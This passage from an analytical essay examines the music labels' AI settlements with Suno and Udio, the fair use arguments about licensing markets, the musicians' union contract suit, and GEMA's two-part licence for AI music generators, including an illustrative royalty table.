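Universal has licensed Udio and is still suing Suno, so it cannot be opposed to all AI music generators. According to *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026), it also launched an AI music platform with the voice company ElevenLabs in September 2026. Universal's announcement with Udio stressed a "licensed and protected environment" in which people share music on Udio itself.

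Universal seems to care about where the songs go, since Udio agreed to keep them inside its service and Suno did not. The dates fit this explanation. Universal and Sony filed their second suit on 18 September, 15 days after Suno began limiting downloads and nine days after it launched v6, so neither change was enough for them.

Bargaining power is another possible reason. Udio called itself "a small company" when it apologised to its users, and a small company may have to accept terms that Suno can refuse. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion (Shulman, 2026, *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation*), so it can afford to litigate beyond 2027. The sum is also more than twice what the second suit against Suno would cost at the rate per work in Anthropic's settlement.

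The funding strengthens Suno, but it also lets the labels demand more because Suno can pay more. Investors agreed on that valuation before the Munich judgment and before Universal and Sony filed their second suit. They may have expected Suno to settle with the remaining labels on terms like Warner's.

Warner has explained its reasons more openly. When it settled with Suno, Kyncl said that Suno's users and revenue were growing fast and that Warner had "seized this opportunity to shape models". His three conditions were licensed models, an opt-in for artists, and terms that reflect the value of music "on and off platform". The last condition suggests that Warner will let users download songs from a service if Warner is paid for them, which would explain how it could accept both Udio's ban on downloads and Suno's limits on them.

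In a staff note of September 2026, Kyncl called licensing the "most effective lever" for protecting artists and songwriters, but added that lawsuits and legislation remain important. In line with this, Warner and Sony sued Anthropic in August. Warner is the smallest of the three majors, and it may have hoped, though this is inference, that an early deal would give it influence over Suno that a later one would not.

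Sony says publicly that licences must come before a launch. That explains why it sued, but not why it is still suing, since Universal and Warner presumably objected to the unlicensed launches too and later accepted money and new terms. Sony may have asked for a higher price, or it may want a court to rule that training requires a licence, but no public information shows which.

By waiting, Sony can cite the other labels' deals in court without having given up any claims of its own. It also takes a risk that Universal and Warner no longer face with Udio. If the New York court rules that the training was fair use, Sony could end up with less than they received for settling.

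### The deals as evidence of a licensing market

The settlements set no precedent on fair use, because no judge decided in any of the three cases whether the training was lawful. They bind only the companies that signed them, and a company may pay to end a lawsuit that it expected to win. The deals may still matter as facts under the fourth fair use factor, market harm.

The labels base their argument on *Texaco*, the New York appeals court's precedent on lost licence fees. Universal and Warner now sell licences to AI music companies, and a company that trains without one avoids the fee. They argue that if a court allowed this, the licensing market would shrink, because Udio would be paying for what a competitor took for free, and the next company to negotiate with Warner would offer less or nothing.

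New products add to this evidence. Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Kyncl says Spotify is one of Warner's partners.

Judge Chhabria objects that this argument is circular, because a fee is due only if the use is not fair. If an offer to sell permission were enough, any copyright owner could defeat a fair use defense, even one raised for a book review.

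The *Texaco* majority knew of the circularity objection. In that case, an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and publishers had set up a clearing house that sold licences for such copies. The judges reasoned that copying without payment is less fair when there is a convenient way to pay than when there is none. This does not fully remove the circularity, but it limits it to markets that are practical and reasonable. The deals help the labels under that test because they are evidence against the claim that nobody could realistically license music for AI training.

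The settlements are only a partial answer, because a few contracts with large companies can cover a great many recordings but leave out musicians who own their own work. The Artist Rights Alliance, a group led by musicians, welcomed the Universal deal as a step towards a legitimate AI market and said that it "must be available to all music creators". This gap matters less if Suno can build a good generator without music from people who have not licensed it, as v6 suggests.

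A later decision of the same appeals court helps Udio more. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a fee with their copyright owner. The court found fair use even though the publisher had paid other owners for similar images. It held that the owner could not count lost licence fees as market harm because the publisher had used the posters for a transformative purpose. By the same reasoning, Udio's deals with Universal and Warner would not stop it from relying on fair use against Sony.

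Under the two New York decisions, the licensing argument depends on the first factor. If a judge finds the training highly transformative, the lost fees don't count against Udio under *Bill Graham*. If the judge finds that Udio copied recordings to make more music for the same listeners, *Texaco* fits better and the deals count against Udio. Neither decision binds Judge Saylor in Boston, who could follow either approach.

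Suno and Udio can also argue that the payments do not show a price for training alone, because the contracts cover voices, likenesses, remixes and the end of a lawsuit as well as training. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, has said that it is wrong to think of the company's partnerships as a way of "acquiring the data to train our models", which helps Suno make this argument. But Suno trained v6 on Warner's music under one of these deals, so training was at least part of what it bought.

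Suno and Udio did most of their copying before any of these agreements, so they can argue that there was no licensing market to harm at the time. The labels can point out that the statute also covers potential markets. Universal also says it had earlier AI-related agreements with YouTube, TikTok and Meta, but it does not explain in its announcement whether those licensed music for training.

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is also a procedural obstacle, because it generally bars the use of a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. The labels could reply that they are citing the deals for a different purpose, to show that a market exists, and a judge might accept that. Suno's licences from BMG and Believe would be easier to use as evidence, since neither company was among the labels that sued in 2024. So would Universal's deal with ElevenLabs,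 if it was not also a settlement. These deals are better evidence of what a willing buyer pays, although every buyer since June 2024 has known that it might be sued if it didn't get a licence.

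## Who is paid under the label deals and under GEMA's licences

An AI company pays whoever controls the rights, and that is often not the person who wrote or played the music. Universal and Warner collect licence money under private contracts and pass some of it on. The label deals are already bringing in money, and a musicians' union is suing for a share of it. GEMA has published a single price for its whole repertoire and would divide the income among songwriters and publishers, but no music generator is publicly known to have taken its licence.

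### What Universal and Warner have promised

Neither Universal nor Warner has announced what percentage artists will get from the label deals, or whether artists will share the money paid for past copying. Universal called its Udio settlement proof of its "commitment to do what's right by our artists and songwriters", and Warner's chief executive called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone".

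A singer's share normally depends on the singer's own contract, and many contracts are older than generative AI. Money from training licences is also hard to divide. A streaming service counts plays, but a training licence can cover a whole catalogue without showing how much any one recording contributed. Money from remixes is easier to divide. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), users of Udio's licensed service, reportedly to be called Starstruck, will have to choose an artist and a recording before they make anything. A label could then pay the artist for each use.

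Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. The union wants the same choice for session musicians, who play on other people's records.

### The musicians' union suit

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents 70,000 professional musicians in the United States and Canada. On 5 June 2026, it sued Universal and Warner in a New York federal court for breach of contract, not copyright infringement. The claim concerns Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deals with Udio and Suno. Sony has settled with neither Udio nor Suno and is not a defendant.

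The contract is the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which the union negotiates with the major labels. It covers instrumental musicians and the arrangers, orchestrators and copyists who prepare their music. Under Article 21(a), a label that uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement" must pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made it for that purpose, under whichever union agreement governs such work. If a record is used in a film, for example, the union's film rates apply. The clause covers recordings made since January 1954.

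The union argues that AI training is a new use of this kind and affects thousands of recordings. It also says that the labels had to tell it which recordings they licensed, to whom and when, but have not done so. It wants damages and a declaration that the labels broke the agreement.

Universal asked the court on 5 August to dismiss the case. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* sets out its main argument, that Article 21(a) sets no rate of its own and only uses the rate in another union agreement. No union agreement covers AI, so there is no rate to apply. The union's lawyer had conceded at a hearing in July that there was "no rate in the Collective Bargaining Agreement for AI use".

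Warner makes the same argument. It adds that Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed the agreement in March 2023. It also says the union is trying to place "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*. The point about dates is weak, because a clause on new uses is meant to cover uses that nobody foresaw. The missing rate is a much bigger problem for the union.

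The union replied on 4 September. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, it made these points:

- The clause has more than one plausible reading, which is enough for the case to continue.
- The agreement already has rates for sampling, meaning the reuse of part of a recording in another song, and these could apply to some of what Suno and Udio do.
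- The duty to give notice is separate from the duty to pay. On the labels' reading, a label that failed to give notice would escape liability for that very failure.

Sampling rates fit Udio's planned remixes better than they fit training, which uses whole recordings. The notice claim looks stronger than the payment claim because it does not depend on a rate. Warner responds that it does not have to give notice of a use that no union agreement covers.

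The union also wants part of the money that the labels received for past infringement. Article 21(a) is a poor basis for this claim because it applies when the label uses a recording, and Suno and Udio made the unlicensed copies. To address this, the union alleges that the settlements also licensed the training retroactively.

At the July hearing, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the music's authors. But he also compared the dispute to the one over rap sampling, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation. Universal's lawyer agreed with his summary that the musicians may be entitled to something but the parties have to negotiate how much. The agreement's video game rates were also negotiated, after a dispute over whether any existing union agreement applied.

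Ramos has paused the exchange of evidence. Written arguments on dismissal were due to end on 11 September, and no ruling has been reported. The union and the labels are negotiating their next agreement, and talks are due to resume on 3 November. A new AI rate could matter more than the lawsuit, because Article 21(a) already applies to decades of old recordings and only the rate is missing.

### GEMA's two-part licence

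GEMA introduced its licence for generative AI in September 2024, two months before it sued OpenAI. According to RightsTech's *GEMA proposes licensing model for AI-generated music* (2024), GEMA argued that a single payment for training data might not be enough, given how much AI-generated music could earn. The licence therefore has two parts, described in GEMA's *Two components*.

Under the first part, the company that runs the generator would pay 30 per cent of the net income from its model or service, including subscription fees. GEMA does not define net income there, but its examples suggest revenue rather than profit. A company that earns little or nothing would still pay a minimum royalty based on how much music its service produces. This part covers both training and the songs the service generates.

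The second part applies to people who later use those songs, for instance as background music or on a streaming platform. GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much as they would for a song written entirely by people.

The licence is meant to cover every generator offered in Germany, wherever the company trained it. The Munich judgment supports only part of this, because it relied heavily on the finding that Suno's models had memorised six songs. A company that trained its model abroad could still argue that it needs no licence if the model had memorised none of GEMA's songs.

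### Who has taken a GEMA licence

Neither Suno nor Udio has announced a licence from GEMA. In answers about its lawsuits, GEMA acknowledged that its licence was "not yet established on the market" and blamed AI companies for using unsettled law as a reason not to pay. GEMA says Suno did not respond to repeated requests to license the songs in the Munich case. OpenAI turned down an offer in 2024, according to World Music Views' *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT’s use of song lyrics*.

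In its response to the judgment, Suno did not indicate that it would sign a GEMA licence. It told Music Week that it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones", and that the court had misunderstood its technology. The judgment covers only six songs, so it does not force Suno to take a licence for GEMA's whole repertoire.

### PLAI, a dataset for other kinds of AI tool

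GEMA does have a customer for a different product, a dataset called PLAI, which it launched on 23 July 2026, eight days before the judgment. PLAI contains about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres. GEMA says the files contain about 57,000 musical works, or roughly three files for each work. The music includes production music, which companies record for use in films and advertisements, and selected works from GEMA's wider repertoire. The dataset also describes the music in detail, including its tempo, key, chords and mood, and where each section of a song begins and ends.

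PLAI covers the rights to both compositions and recordings. GEMA normally handles only compositions, so it worked with five partners, including the production music company Sonoton, which supplied the recordings. A developer can therefore get everything it needs under one contract. GEMA promises contributors "proportionate, appropriate remuneration" but gave no rates at launch.

PLAI's first customer is Klangio, a company in Karlsruhe whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA intends PLAI only for tools like this, which do not generate songs or compete with the music they are trained on. Companies like Suno would need the two-part licence instead. PLAI would also be very small for them, with less than one per cent as many recordings as the tens of millions Suno used for its earlier models. PLAI is good evidence that one body can license both sets of rights together, but not that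 GEMA's price for generators is workable.

### One song under three licences

In a simple example, a song has one songwriter, one publisher, one singer and one label. An AI company pays 100 euros for the right to use the recording, 100 euros for the right to use the composition, or both. The singer's contract gives her 20 per cent of the label's income from the recording. The songwriter gets 60 per cent of the income from the composition, and the publisher gets 40 per cent.

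These amounts are invented, except for the 9 per cent deduction for GEMA's costs. GEMA's *Significantly higher royalties for music creators* gives that rate for streaming and download income in 2026. GEMA may charge a different rate for AI licences.

| Recipient | Deal for recordings only | Deal for recordings and compositions | GEMA licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter | 0 | 60.00 | 54.60 |
| Publisher | 0 | 40.00 | 36.40 |
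| Singer | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Label | 80.00 | 80.00 | 0 |
| GEMA's costs | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Total paid, in euros | 100.00 | 200.00 | 100.00 |

A singer who wrote her own song would collect both shares. A session guitarist would get nothing from GEMA for playing on the recording. The AFM and the labels are arguing about whether the label owes the guitarist anything under the other two deals.

The middle column applies only if someone can license both the recording and the composition. A company like Warner can license both in one deal only if its own publishing business controls the composition. If an independent publisher controls it, Warner can license only the recording, and the AI company has to make a second deal for the composition.

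### Why a label's licence may not be enough

If Suno trains on a Warner recording of a song by a GEMA member, Warner can permit the use of the recording but not of the melody and harmony. Suno could infringe the songwriter's rights if the model memorises the song and Suno offers the model in Germany, even though it paid Warner for the recording.

Warner's deal with Suno also covers compositions, but it may not be enough to license them in Germany. GEMA says its members, who include publishers, have transferred to it the rights to use their works in generative AI. If so, a publisher that belongs to GEMA may have no such rights left to license for Germany. Who holds the rights to a particular song depends on contracts that are not public.

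A GEMA licence, by contrast, covers compositions but not the rights of performers and labels, so a company that trains a generator on commercial recordings may need permission for both the compositions and the recordings.

### Objections to the label deals

Secrecy makes the labels' promises hard to check. Musicians cannot tell whether they have received a fair share because they do not know the total, and the union says it does not even know which recordings the deals cover. The labels can reply that companies often keep prices confidential, and that their deals already pay while GEMA's licence for generators has no known customers. It is reasonable to hide the price from competitors, but that does not explain why the union should not have a list of recordings.

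Houghton (2026) points out in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* that the labels insist AI companies must pay for training on recordings, but resist paying the musicians who played on them. Universal answers that it makes AI deals so that artists and songwriters "are compensated", and that it will settle the union's concerns in negotiations. The labels' inconsistency is a good argument for a fair rate in the next agreement, but it is less useful in court, where the union has to show what the present agreement requires.

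Consent is harder to arrange than payment. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) raises the question of whether a label that owns a recording can also bargain away the performers' interests. The union wants every musician to be able to refuse AI training. An orchestral recording may have 80 players, and if each had a veto, one refusal could keep the recording out of a deal that the other 79 wanted. Guaranteeing payment instead would avoid this problem, but it would not satisfy a musician who objects to training however much it pays.

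### Objections to GEMA's licence

The price is the most obvious obstacle. On Suno's ten-dollar plan, 30 per cent would be up to three dollars a month from each subscriber, for compositions alone. If the labels asked for the same share for recordings, Suno would have four dollars left for computing, staff and all other costs. GEMA argues that training a generator is one of the most intensive ways of using music, and that the resulting songs compete with its members' work. That may justify a high price, but nobody has yet shown that a company running a generator can pay it and stay in business.

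A single licence also leaves individual songwriters with less choice. Warner promises that songwriters can decide whether users may make new songs from their compositions, whereas GEMA negotiates for its members as a group. However, GEMA's members' assembly voted in 2022 to let it reserve their rights against AI mining, and an unknown songwriter would have little power to negotiate alone. Developers also benefit from dealing with one society instead of thousands of writers and publishers. But GEMA's description of the licence covers only what companies would pay, not how GEMA would divide the money among songs, a task as difficult for GEMA as for the labels.

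The second part of the licence has the weakest legal basis. GEMA justifies it by saying that AI-made songs contain protected elements of the works used for training. This is true of the outputs in the Munich case, but a song that resembles no existing work copies nothing that copyright protects. A café that plays such a song would be compensating GEMA's members for competition from AI, and the Munich court did not rule that copyright entitles them to such compensation.
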